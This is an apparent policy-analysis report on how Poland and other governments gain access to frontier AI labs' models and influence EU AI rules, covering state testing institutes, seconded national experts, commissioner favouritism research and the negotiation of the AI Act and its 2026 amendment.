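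It is harder to separate Britain's technical skill from its relationship with Washington. The two countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes network, and the British and American institutes test some models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington was deciding which allies could have the most capable cyber models, and that Britain was one of only a few countries initially allowed to evaluate Mythos. CEPA goes further and says the British institute was the only non-American body given access to judge the model's safety.

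If CEPA is right, good relations with Washington cannot have been enough. Canada and Australia also belong to Five Eyes and helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, but neither seems to have tested Mythos in April. Britain differed from them in having a larger and more experienced group of testers.

### Six governments and agencies compared

The table compares the rival explanations. It uses population as a measure of market size, which is crude because a rich country buys more AI per person than a poor one. The second column lists only founders, chief executives and chief scientists, because no lab publishes the nationalities of its other staff.

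| Government or agency | Nationals among founders and top leaders of leading labs | Population (millions) | State testing capacity | Ties with Washington | Access obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland (NASK) | Pachocki and Zaremba at OpenAI | 37 | Small AI safety centre, strong cyber team | NATO | OpenAI cyber model, July 2026; research agreement, October 2026 |
| Britain (AI Security Institute) | Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Jack Clark at Anthropic | 69 | Over 100 technical staff | NATO, Five Eyes | Mythos Preview, April 2026; other leading models before release |
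| Germany (BSI) | None known | 84 | National cyber agency and a newer AI institute | NATO | Talks about Mythos but no testing, April 2026; OpenAI cyber partnership with Germany by July 2026 |
| EU (ENISA) | Not comparable | 450 | EU cyber agency, with the AI Office alongside | Most members in NATO | OpenAI cyber partnership by July 2026; Mythos 5, September 2026 |
| South Korea | None known | 52 | State AI institute | Treaty ally | OpenAI research agreement, June 2026; cyber partnership by July 2026 |
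| Japan | None known | 123 | State AI institute | Treaty ally | OpenAI research agreement by June 2026; cyber partnership by July 2026 |

Market size is a poor explanation for who got Mythos first, since the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain and waited five months longer. Supporters of EU law can fairly object that this mostly tested the EU's market without its law, because the AI Office could not compel anyone until August. The Office can now demand access to a model that Anthropic sells in Europe, so the next restricted model will be a better test of those powers.

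The earlier agreements with South Korea and Japan show that a country does not need nationals at the top of a lab to reach an agreement with it. The Korean agreement resembles Poland's in content. It covers exchanging technical information and developing tests suited to the Korean language, which is similar to NASK's interest in how models behave in different languages.

Britain's access to AI labs is hard to interpret because it has several possible explanations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, is British and has spoken up for outside testing, so a sceptic could say that Britain got access to Mythos through him. But the British institute has also reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Clark's support would not explain those agreements, whereas a good team of testers would explain access to all four companies.

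There are too few cases to measure how much each factor contributes, and several factors overlap. Countries close to Washington, for example, also set up institutes early. The pattern fits testing capacity best, with American approval as a condition for the most sensitive models. OpenAI gives similar reasons in an account of its work with the American and British institutes, saying it wants to develop AI with allied governments that bring "deep expertise in machine learning, national security, and metrology" (the science of measurement).

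### Poland at OpenAI and at Anthropic

Comparing two labs as well as two countries gives a better test. OpenAI has Poles in senior posts, while Anthropic has none that are publicly known. Germany can serve as the comparison country because it has no known founder or chief scientist at either lab.

By early July, OpenAI had given both Poland and Germany a cyber partnership, and neither country is publicly known to have had Mythos by then. If we count only whether a country had access to each lab's cyber models, the gap between the two labs was the same for both countries. On this measure, Poland's researchers brought it no more access from OpenAI than Germany had.

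The same calculation gives a different result for research agreements. Poland has one with OpenAI, and Germany had none in June. If Germany still has none, and neither country has one with Anthropic, the difference is 1 in Poland's favour. This is the best quantitative evidence for favouritism, but it rests on a single agreement with no budget. CERT Polska's router work, which came only weeks earlier, could explain the agreement just as well.

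A count of yes and no answers also doesn't measure the quality of a lab's help. Pachocki's colleagues might answer NASK's emails faster than the BSI's, or give NASK better technical support, and no public record would show it.

Another test is whether a lab treats a country differently as the country's researchers join and leave. Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024, but Poland's first known access to a restricted OpenAI model came more than two years later, when many other countries also got access. Three of the five people at OpenAI whom Rzeczpospolita counted as Poles left in the year before the NASK agreement, so Poland's access grew as its presence at the lab shrank. The two most senior stayed, however, so the departures are not evidence against the view that only senior people matter.

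It would be more informative to know who at OpenAI first suggested working with NASK, and whether Pachocki or Zaremba was consulted. If either of them made the introduction, that would be modest evidence for the benefit that placement advocates describe.

### What migrants do for business ties

Economists have better evidence that migrants connect their employers with their countries of origin, though it concerns ordinary business. In *Ethnic Innovation and U.S. Multinational Firm Activity* (2013), Fritz Foley and William Kerr inferred the ethnicity of American multinationals' inventors from the names on patents, then compared the patents with data on the same companies' foreign subsidiaries. When inventors of one ethnicity came to produce a larger share of a company's patents, the company tended to have a larger share of its foreign activity in countries associated with that ethnicity. These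 inventors also seemed to help companies set up abroad without a local partner.

This makes it plausible that Polish researchers would help build ties between OpenAI and Poland. An engineer who knows the universities and speaks the language can tell an employer whom to hire and which firms are good. It is not entirely clear which causes which, since a company that plans to expand in a country may start by recruiting people who know it. Foley and Kerr also studied many inventors across many companies, so we can't use their result to predict what two senior people will do at one lab.

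OpenAI has at least one business tie of this kind. In December 2025 it was buying Neptune.ai, a Polish-founded start-up that makes tools for developing AI models (Notes from Poland, 2025). OpenAI trains some of the world's largest models and would have a use for such tools wherever they came from, but a Polish chief scientist might well have heard of Neptune sooner than an American one.

The sale was surely good news for Neptune's founders and investors. One backer was delighted that the team would keep growing where the technology could have the greatest impact. It is less clear whether Poland gained. For a government that wants AI expertise at home, the sale meant that one of the country's more successful AI companies now belonged to an American lab.

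A company can decide alone whether to open a subsidiary or buy another firm, though the decision also has to make commercial sense. Access to a model that can attack computer networks is a matter of national security, and during 2026 the American government had a say in it. Personal ties probably matter less in decisions about such access than in choosing where to open an office.

### How far access changes what a lab does

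The British institute has the kind of access to AI labs that NASK might hope for in a few years. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes access to their models, to the filters that block dangerous requests, and to training data. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons. CEPA says OpenAI fixed all of them before the release.

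That is influence in the strict sense, unless OpenAI would have found the same weaknesses by itself. It probably would have found some of them. But despite its resources, OpenAI had missed them until then and was about to release the model, so the institute very likely made GPT-5 safer than it would otherwise have been.

Like other state AI institutes, though, it cannot enforce its findings and depends on the labs' permission. A lab that disliked the findings could stop sharing its models at any time, though this would somewhat damage its reputation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

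CERT Polska has less say than that, because it received a finished OpenAI model and used it to find flaws in another company's software. The October agreement could give Poland more say, because it covers testing OpenAI's systems and improving their safeguards. For that to happen, OpenAI has to give NASK a model to test before release, NASK has to find something the company missed, and OpenAI has to act on it. Polish researchers in San Francisco might help NASK get early access, but whether it finds anything new depends on the testers it can hire in Warsaw.

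## Whether officials in EU institutions favour their home countries

Poland nominates one of the European Commission's 27 members and can lend civil servants to the Commission's staff. Under EU law, none of these people may take instructions from the Polish government. Research suggests that commissioners still favour their own countries somewhat. There is much less evidence of favouritism among ordinary officials, the people a placement programme can help.

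### What the rules forbid

Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union bars commissioners from seeking or taking instructions from any government. Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU civil servants, bars officials from doing the same and requires them to work solely in the interests of the Union.

Under Article 27, the institutions must recruit the ablest people from as wide a range of member states as possible, and never reserve a post for citizens of one country. If some nationalities are badly under-represented for no objective reason, the institutions can take steps to correct this, but they still have to choose on merit. The recruitment competitions that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne wanted for under-represented countries would also have to choose on merit.

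A national government chooses its country's candidate for commissioner, often a former minister, and can later reward that person with another nomination or a job at home. Most permanent officials won their posts in a competition and keep them whoever governs their home country. If nationality affects the Commission's decisions, the effect should therefore be greatest among commissioners.

### Civil servants on loan

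Seconded national experts stay on their home government's payroll while they work for the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), the first stay lasts six months to two years. The Commission can extend it to four years in total, or six in exceptional cases. Suvarierol and van den Berg describe these experts as practically "torn between two employers".

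The Commission has rules meant to stop seconded experts from favouring their home countries. The experts may not take instructions from anyone outside the Commission or pass on unpublished information without permission. They cannot manage a team, even while its manager is away, or negotiate on the Commission's behalf. Before they start, they and their home employers must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest.

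The home government can still put strong pressure on a seconded expert, because it can end the secondment with three months' notice, or immediately if its essential interests require it. The expert also has to go back to work there afterwards, so a Polish expert who annoys her ministry while in Brussels may face consequences when she returns to Warsaw.

Governments also have some control over who applies, because the Commission accepts applications only through each country's permanent representation, in effect its embassy to the EU. The Commission then selects from the applicants in an open procedure, and it would have to correct the imbalance if one country supplied far too many experts.

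### Commissioners and farm money

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the EU budget. *Towards the Greater Good* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) found that a country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, worth €850 million a year on average, when its commissioner held the agriculture portfolio. Before they got the post, these countries' shares had not been trending differently from other countries', so the increase was probably not a trend already under way.

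Such an effect should be easiest to find in agriculture. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the agriculture commissioner is the only one solely responsible for a particular fund. Farm spending was also the largest part of the budget, and Gehring and Schneider note in an earlier version of the paper that the commissioner had significant leeway. Their result is good evidence that a commissioner's nationality can matter, but most commissioners have no comparable fund to direct.

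The evidence on legislation is harder to interpret. *Loose Ties or Strong Bonds* (Killermann, 2016) analysed 687 contested proposals on which the Council voted between 1999 and 2014. A government was less likely to vote against a proposal if the responsible commissioner came from its own country. This may be because commissioners write proposals that suit their governments. But ministers may also be reluctant to embarrass a compatriot, in which case the proposal could have been the same under any other commissioner.

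Thomson and Dumont (2022), in *A comparison of two views on the European Commission*, looked at policy positions instead of votes. They found that the Commission tended to agree more with the responsible commissioner's home state than with other states, a pattern they call the "national Commissioner dividend". The pattern held in a wide range of circumstances. Their analysis covers 359 issues, and both the Commission and the home state had taken a position on 316 of them.

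However, agreement between a commissioner's proposal and their home country's position does not prove influence. In 2006 the Commission proposed opening Europe's postal markets fully by 2009. The commissioner in charge was Charlie McCreevy, a former Irish finance minister, and the proposal was close to what Ireland wanted. But Germany and the northern member states had already opened their own markets and wanted much the same thing. A German or Danish commissioner might well have made the same proposal.

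Other evidence is mixed. Killermann's doctoral thesis found that nationality had no decisive effect on commissioners' speeches. It also found that members of the European Parliament elected in 2009 were less likely to oppose a proposal from a commissioner of their own nationality, using data on more than 310,000 individual votes. It did not find this in the previous Parliament.

The commissioner in charge of AI, Henna Virkkunen, is Finnish. If her nationality affects AI policy, Finland is the country most likely to benefit. A Polish government that wanted the same advantage would have to win the AI portfolio when governments and the Commission's president bargain over a new Commission, and giving young engineers career advice would not help it do that.

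### Why officials tend to follow their department

According to LSE (2013), numerous studies using different methods have found that the department Commission officials work in is the best predictor of how they behave. For example, when officials were asked which policies the EU should have more control over, their answers depended more on their department than on their nationality. Department was the better predictor even for national experts on short secondments, who have little time to absorb the Commission's culture.

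Seconded experts are the officials most likely to favour their home countries, because they have the most to lose there. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, found that these experts were more attached to the Commission than one might expect, especially if they felt it treated them like permanent staff. The evidence is a survey of all 1,098 experts seconded to the Commission in early 2011, of whom about 400 replied (Policy & Politics, *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission*, 2015). Trondal and colleagues concluded that such experts are probably fairly independent of their governments in practice.

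This is reassuring, but nearly two-thirds of the experts did not reply, and any expert who was secretly taking orders from a ministry had a good reason not to. Those who did reply were describing their own loyalties, and people can favour their country without noticing. A better test would compare drafts by seconded experts and permanent officials on similar subjects, and check whether the experts' drafts were closer to their own governments' positions.

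Any loyalty the experts feel towards the Commission seems to be temporary. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008), in *The compound machinery of government*, surveyed and interviewed current and former seconded experts and found that most of the Commission's influence on how they thought disappeared after they left. A ministry that lends someone to Brussels for four years can therefore expect to get back a national official who knows the Commission well.

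### Why farm money is a poor guide to AI rules

An agriculture commissioner can send more money to one country's farmers and less to another's. An official who decides how OpenAI must test a model for cyber abilities can't favour Poland in the same way, because OpenAI will run the same test for the whole EU and any protection the test provides will reach the other member states too.

It is also less clear what each country wants. Every government would like more farm money, but few have a settled position on how long testers should spend trying to break a model's safeguards, so most officials have no national position to favour. France has a clearer interest because the rules cover models developed by the French company Mistral. A French official might be tempted to treat Mistral leniently, or to support rules that are stricter for its American rivals.

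Even then, the official would seldom decide alone. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes technical, legal and policy specialists investigating possible breaches together, sometimes with national authorities. An official who slanted the evidence would have to get it past these colleagues, and then past the company's lawyers.

However, some jobs in the AI Office involve money for particular places. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025), published in December, advertised a post in the unit responsible for AI innovation policy. The expert would act as project officer for a few of the centres that help businesses adopt digital technology or test AI products. A Polish expert could be too lenient with a centre in Poland, but the unit could avoid this simply by assigning the expert to centres in other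 countries.

### Who works at the AI Office

After Anthropic revealed Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical staff to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

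The safety unit does most of its enforcement work alongside a unit for regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission hopes to add about 40 contract posts in 2027, budget permitting, for a total of about 111. The organisation Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

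There seems to be no public breakdown of the Office's staff by nationality. If each country's share of the staff matched its share of the EU's population, about 12 of the 140 would be Polish, including three or four in the safety unit. With numbers this small, one good recruit would noticeably increase Poland's presence.

Transformer reported in 2025 that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities had slowed the AI Office's hiring and left it fewer candidates to choose from. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, thought the pressure reflected an unwritten political preference, not a formal quota. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and at least two AI Office staff moved there that year.

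The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow hiring can be. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford. Having an adviser at all was probably more important for the Office than which country the adviser came from.

The AI Office has relied on seconded experts from the start. In May 2024 the European Commission (2024) asked member states for 20: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. If it had filled every post and all 20 experts were still there, national governments would be paying about one in seven of the Office's staff.

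Governments do not always make full use of these openings. The European Commission first advertised the innovation policy post with a deadline of 25 November 2025, then issued the December notice with a new deadline in February. It did not explain why it readvertised the post, but the first round may have produced no suitable candidate. The Polish government posted the notice on its website, and a ministry with a qualified person to spare could have put them forward without setting up a placement programme.

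The Commission itself will pay the staff in the 40 contract posts planned for 2027, on contracts that start at one year and can run to six. The time limit makes the jobs less attractive to someone with a secure career, but it also means that people with experience of supervising leading AI labs will regularly be looking for work. KRiBSI, Poland's AI regulator, could try to hire some of them, whatever their nationality.

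### Sixty experts, at most three per country

The AI Act's Scientific Panel has more explicit nationality rules. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires one to three members from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries.

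The European Commission publishes each member's nationality:

| Members per country | EU countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | None |
| 2 | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | Britain, Canada, United States |
| 1 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | Australia, China, Egypt, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine |

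The panel has 47 members from EU countries and one each from Iceland and Norway. That makes 49, one more than the required minimum of 48. Poland has the maximum of three: Sebastian Cygert, Jakub Growiec and Katarzyna Wac. Germany also has three, although far more AI researchers work there. Poland would probably have fewer seats if the Commission had ignored nationality.

Three seats are not enough to control the panel's decisions. At least 31 members must agree before the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead the Commission to investigate, and 20 must support a request for the Commission to demand information from a developer. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They also publish declarations of their interests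 and may not work for an AI provider.

A member is more likely to have influence by knowing something the others don't. Ireland has only one seat, but the panel nominated its Irish member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. An expert with a better way to monitor models could have been very useful there, whatever their nationality.

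Poland can also benefit from the 57 members who are not Polish. A national regulator such as KRiBSI can ask the panel for help with its cases. If KRiBSI had to work out whether a fault in a Polish hiring tool came from the American model it is built on, the panel member best able to help might be Swedish or Canadian.

### What a country can gain without favouritism

Polish officials in Brussels can also benefit Poland by helping its government understand what the Commission is doing. The seconded expert in the innovation policy unit, for example, was to be a contact point for member states and prepare material for the AI Board. Someone in that job learns what each government cares about and who in the Commission makes the decisions.

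Such an expert must not send Warsaw an unpublished draft without permission, but can explain how a published proposal is meant to work or tell a ministry which unit to call. The Commission's secondment rules list the exchange of experience and knowledge of European policies as one reason for the scheme. After returning home, the expert still has a duty of discretion but can use a general understanding of how the Commission works.

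This knowledge is probably more useful to a small ministry than to a large one that already has many contacts in Brussels. It helps only if someone in Warsaw has the time and skill to act on it. Poland already has a representative on the AI Board and receives legislative proposals through official channels, so a helpful contact may save a few weeks without changing the law.

Officials can also use their expertise to improve AI rules for everyone, which is the main aim of some advocates of placement. The research on departments suggests that placement could serve that aim, because a recruit to the safety unit will probably act like a safety official, regardless of any national interest. But if the job largely determines how people behave, another competent recruit might have done much the same.

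### Whether seeking influence corrupts the office

The main ethical objection is that EU officials hold their powers on behalf of everyone in the EU, so a government that helps someone into a post in the hope of favours wants something the official has no right to give. Even if the official refuses, colleagues may start to wonder whom they can trust. If all 27 governments did this, the Commission would become another place for them to bargain, and smaller countries would lose some of the protection that an independent Commission gives them.

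The danger is especially clear in enforcement. If an official investigating a company had taken instructions from a government, the company could argue in court that the investigation was unfair. A country that tried to influence the case could therefore end up helping the company escape a large fine.

Defenders of secondment can reply that it is open and lawful. The Commission asks governments to put people forward, knows who pays them and limits what they can do. Governments may also train applicants or tell them about vacancies. For the Scientific Panel, a national authority can write a statement confirming a candidate's expertise. None of this requires the successful candidate to do anything for the government in return.

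This is a good defence of helping people get these jobs, but it does not justify everything a government might ask of them later. The Polish government may ask a Polish official to explain a published proposal, but it must not tell her how to change it. Ireland's strategy could blur this distinction, which is presumably why Byrne stressed that Irish officials should work for the whole EU. A sensible test is whether the government would be comfortable seeing its request in a newspaper.

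Private organisations have less room to use secondment. The Commission normally accepts seconded experts only from public administrations and international organisations, to protect itself from private interests. It can make exceptions, usually case by case, for other public bodies and for non-profit universities and research organisations. A charity that wants to place an AI safety researcher in the Commission would therefore do better to help them apply for one of the contract posts, where the Commission would be their only employer and pay their salary.

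## What shaped the AI Act: people, companies or votes

Officials in Brussels can draft a rule on AI, but national governments and the European Parliament decide whether it becomes law, and companies lobby both. Enough drafts remain from four disputes between 2023 and 2026 for an outsider to work out roughly what each side got.

### How many votes a government needs

Most EU laws need a qualified majority in the Council. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. The Council updates the population shares every year. For 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives Germany 18.47%, France 15.18%, Italy 13.19%, Spain 10.86% and Poland 8.29%.

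France, Germany and Italy together have 46.84% of the EU's population, well over the 35% that a group must exceed to deny a law's supporters the 65% they need. But the EU treaties also require a blocking group to have at least four members, though the fourth could be as small as Malta. If only those three governments opposed a law, it would pass, although its supporters would represent just 53% of the population.

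| Governments voting against | Share of EU population, 2026 | Can they block a law? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 46.84% | No, a fourth government is needed |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 46.97% | Yes |
| Poland | 8.29% | No |
| Poland, Spain, Belgium, Greece, Austria | 26.11% | No |
| Poland, Spain, Belgium, Greece, Austria, Italy | 39.30% | Yes |

Poland therefore needs several partners, usually including at least one large country. Governments seldom carry out a threat to block a law, because the Council tends to keep negotiating until nearly everyone can accept the text. All 27 governments endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, including the three that had fought hardest over it. A large share of the votes mostly gives other governments a reason to listen during negotiations.

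### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

By autumn 2023, Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, then often called foundation models. On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's technical committee on telecommunications, Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against such duties. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

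France, Germany and Italy wanted foundation model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking them (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Binding rules would apply only to high-risk uses. Fortune (2023) explained that the law would then cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it. The three countries had 47% of the EU's population at the time, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

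Two young companies had been asking for something similar. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up backed by SAP and Bosch, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the company had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also invited to the cabinet's summer retreat.

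The French company, Mistral, had 22 employees. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after it was founded. They also had dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up invited to the dinner, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

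Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until May 2022. His case helps show whether people or companies matter more, because he argued on both sides of the debate over regulation. As a minister, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if European rules then differed from American ones. A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He had close ties to Macron throughout, so his new business probably explains the change better than his contacts do. The arrival of ChatGPT in the meantime may also have contributed.

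Corporate Europe Observatory says France's ethics authority had forbidden Cédric O to lobby his former government colleagues. In June 2024 the authority confirmed it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file does not mean it found wrongdoing.

A company's access to ministers also does not prove that it changed their minds. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal memo in the German economy ministry had already recommended making the ministry more visible in AI. Both governments wanted national companies that could compete with American ones, so the start-ups may have given ministers arguments for something they already favoured. Italy's position is even harder to explain by lobbying, since no Italian company appears in a similar role in accounts of the dispute.

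France also got its way on the Act's exemption for national security, which had little to do with Mistral. Csernatoni writes that a group of governments led by France was the main force behind the exemption.

### What Parliament's negotiators kept

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before releasing a model.

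After 36 hours of talks in December, Parliament and the governments compromised. The deal imposed transparency duties on developers of general-purpose models and applied the strictest rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that the deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, and says that GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

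Still, the three governments had wanted no binding rules for these models and had to accept some, which the AI Office can now enforce against OpenAI and Anthropic. Parliament's main leverage was its veto. Both sides also wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024.

Benifei's nationality would have been a poor guide to his position, since the Italian government opposed it. He belonged to an opposition party at home and was negotiating for Parliament. Tudorache came from a country with about 4% of the EU's population and no leading lab, but he had earlier chaired Parliament's special committee on AI. His knowledge of the subject probably helped him become co-rapporteur, which gave him a say in the law that an outside expert would have lacked.

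A group of outside experts also sided with Parliament, writing to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping the rules for foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They got part of what they wanted, but Parliament had held the same position since June, so it is unclear whether their letter made a difference.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act left many details to the Code of Practice, and outside experts wrote much of it. The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting groups. They included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, neither of whom represented a government. Bengio, a computer scientist based in Montreal, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast that the AI Act would influence other countries, was vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally.

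Companies heavily lobbied the Code's drafters and the Commission. In spring 2025 two campaign groups claimed that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission denied giving these companies more access than others. Publishers complained that the drafts conflicted with copyright law, while technology companies found them too restrictive. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) reports that the Code was due on 2 May but was delayed after such objections. It appeared in July.

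Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs found the right balance. OpenAI's renewed attention to harmful manipulation, a risk the Code lists, is better evidence that the chairs' wording mattered. But the Code doesn't name the author of each passage, so nobody can credit the manipulation item to one expert, let alone to that expert's country. OpenAI would also have had much less reason to follow the Code without a law behind it.

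In June 2025 Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the duties for general-purpose models should be delayed if the Code was not ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). There was no time to change the law before August, so he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court over the missed deadline. The Commission was discussing a delay only for high-risk systems. The Code then appeared, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

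### How Poland promoted a delay

Poland had more success with the high-risk rules, or at least with getting governments to discuss them while it held the Council's rotating presidency. The country with the presidency chairs most meetings and sets much of their agenda, though the other governments expect it to mediate impartially.

In April 2025 the Polish presidency met the Commission and 13 business groups, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, to discuss simplifying digital law. It summarised its consultations in a note to ministers, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One of the many ideas in the note was to "stop the clock" on laws such as the AI Act if companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The note attributes this idea to the people consulted rather than to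 Poland.

Standerski was less reserved when ministers met on 6 June, and promoted a delay himself. Virkkunen, the AI commissioner, did not rule it out, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Standerski later welcomed her openness as a shift. The US Chamber of Commerce announced its strong support on the day of the meeting, in a post by Helzer and Torres (2025).

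The Commission proposed a delay that November, but Poland was probably not the reason. Three days before the June meeting, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that the Commission was already considering one. The EU had recently delayed its sustainability laws in the same way, and the AI standards were late. Poland may have made it easier for the Commission to act by giving other governments an early chance to voice the same concern.

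In a separate paper, Poland proposed suspending fines for six to twelve months while national authorities continued to supervise companies, according to CADE Project's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Austria argued for something similar in 2026. The amended Act instead postpones the high-risk duties themselves, so for now the authorities have no such duties to supervise.

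### What Poland won in the 2026 amendment

During the negotiations on the amendment, Poland cared most about a different deadline. The AI Act requires systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply. Poland called its opposition to this delay "a key red line" in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments from 21 governments.

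Poland explained in its comments that the marks are meant for platforms, fact-checkers and regulators, who need them to find manipulated content. It was worried about elections and the geopolitical situation, and wanted to keep the original date of 2 August 2026. As a fallback, it suggested starting the duty on 2 November and the fines three months later. Spain, Belgium, Greece and Austria also opposed the extra six months. Together with Poland, they had the 26% shown in the table, which was too little to block the delay.

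Their objections did not seem to move the Council at first. Cyprus held the presidency by then, and its summary of changes in the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), does not mention the marking deadline. But Parliament then chose 2 November, the same date as Poland's fallback, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Polish officials may have persuaded members of Parliament, or each side may simply have halved the Commission's six months.

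The final law set the deadline at 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed and one month later than Poland's fallback date. This is the closest Poland came to changing a rule that binds OpenAI and Anthropic. Parliament probably deserves more of the credit, because it could block the law and Poland could not.

### What other governments won

Hungary, with 2% of the EU's population, had an easier request. Every member state has to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI products under supervision. Hungary asked to delay the deadline to 2 December 2027, arguing that sandboxes would mostly serve developers of high-risk systems and so be of little use before the high-risk rules applied. Italy asked for the same delay, and Cyprus put it in the next draft. The final law gives governments until 2 August 2027.

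Spain proposed a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported it, while Finland feared that adding bans would delay the whole amendment. A scandal over sexual images created with the chatbot Grok had made the subject urgent, and the ban became law. Spain did not need a leading lab to achieve this, but it did need to have a proposal ready when other governments wanted to act.

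Germany wanted further changes to the AI Act and got much of what it asked for. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives he would seek an exemption for industrial AI where possible. Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that Germany's machinery association welcomed this and wanted the EU to stop regulating AI in machines under two laws at once. Some members of the European Parliament wanted the same. Disagreement over how to treat products covered by other safety laws delayed the deal from April to May.

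According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the final amendment exempts machinery from the direct application of the Act. The Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the existing machinery law. Germany succeeded partly because of its manufacturers, which use AI but are not leading labs, and partly because it has 18% of the EU's population. It also had allies in Parliament, so it is unclear from the outcome how much each factor mattered.

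Germany, Ireland and Estonia, as well as Parliament, asked to replace the flexible dates for the high-risk rules with fixed ones, and the Cypriot presidency had put fixed dates in its own draft by February. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, less than five weeks before the original high-risk rules would have started.

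### What holding the presidency adds

Cyprus has 0.22% of the EU's population, yet its officials wrote the drafts that the other 26 governments negotiated over. They also made changes of their own. For example, they judged that a plan to let national governments and the Commission arrange real-world AI tests by voluntary agreement was legally doubtful, so they replaced it with conditions written into the law. They explained why in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

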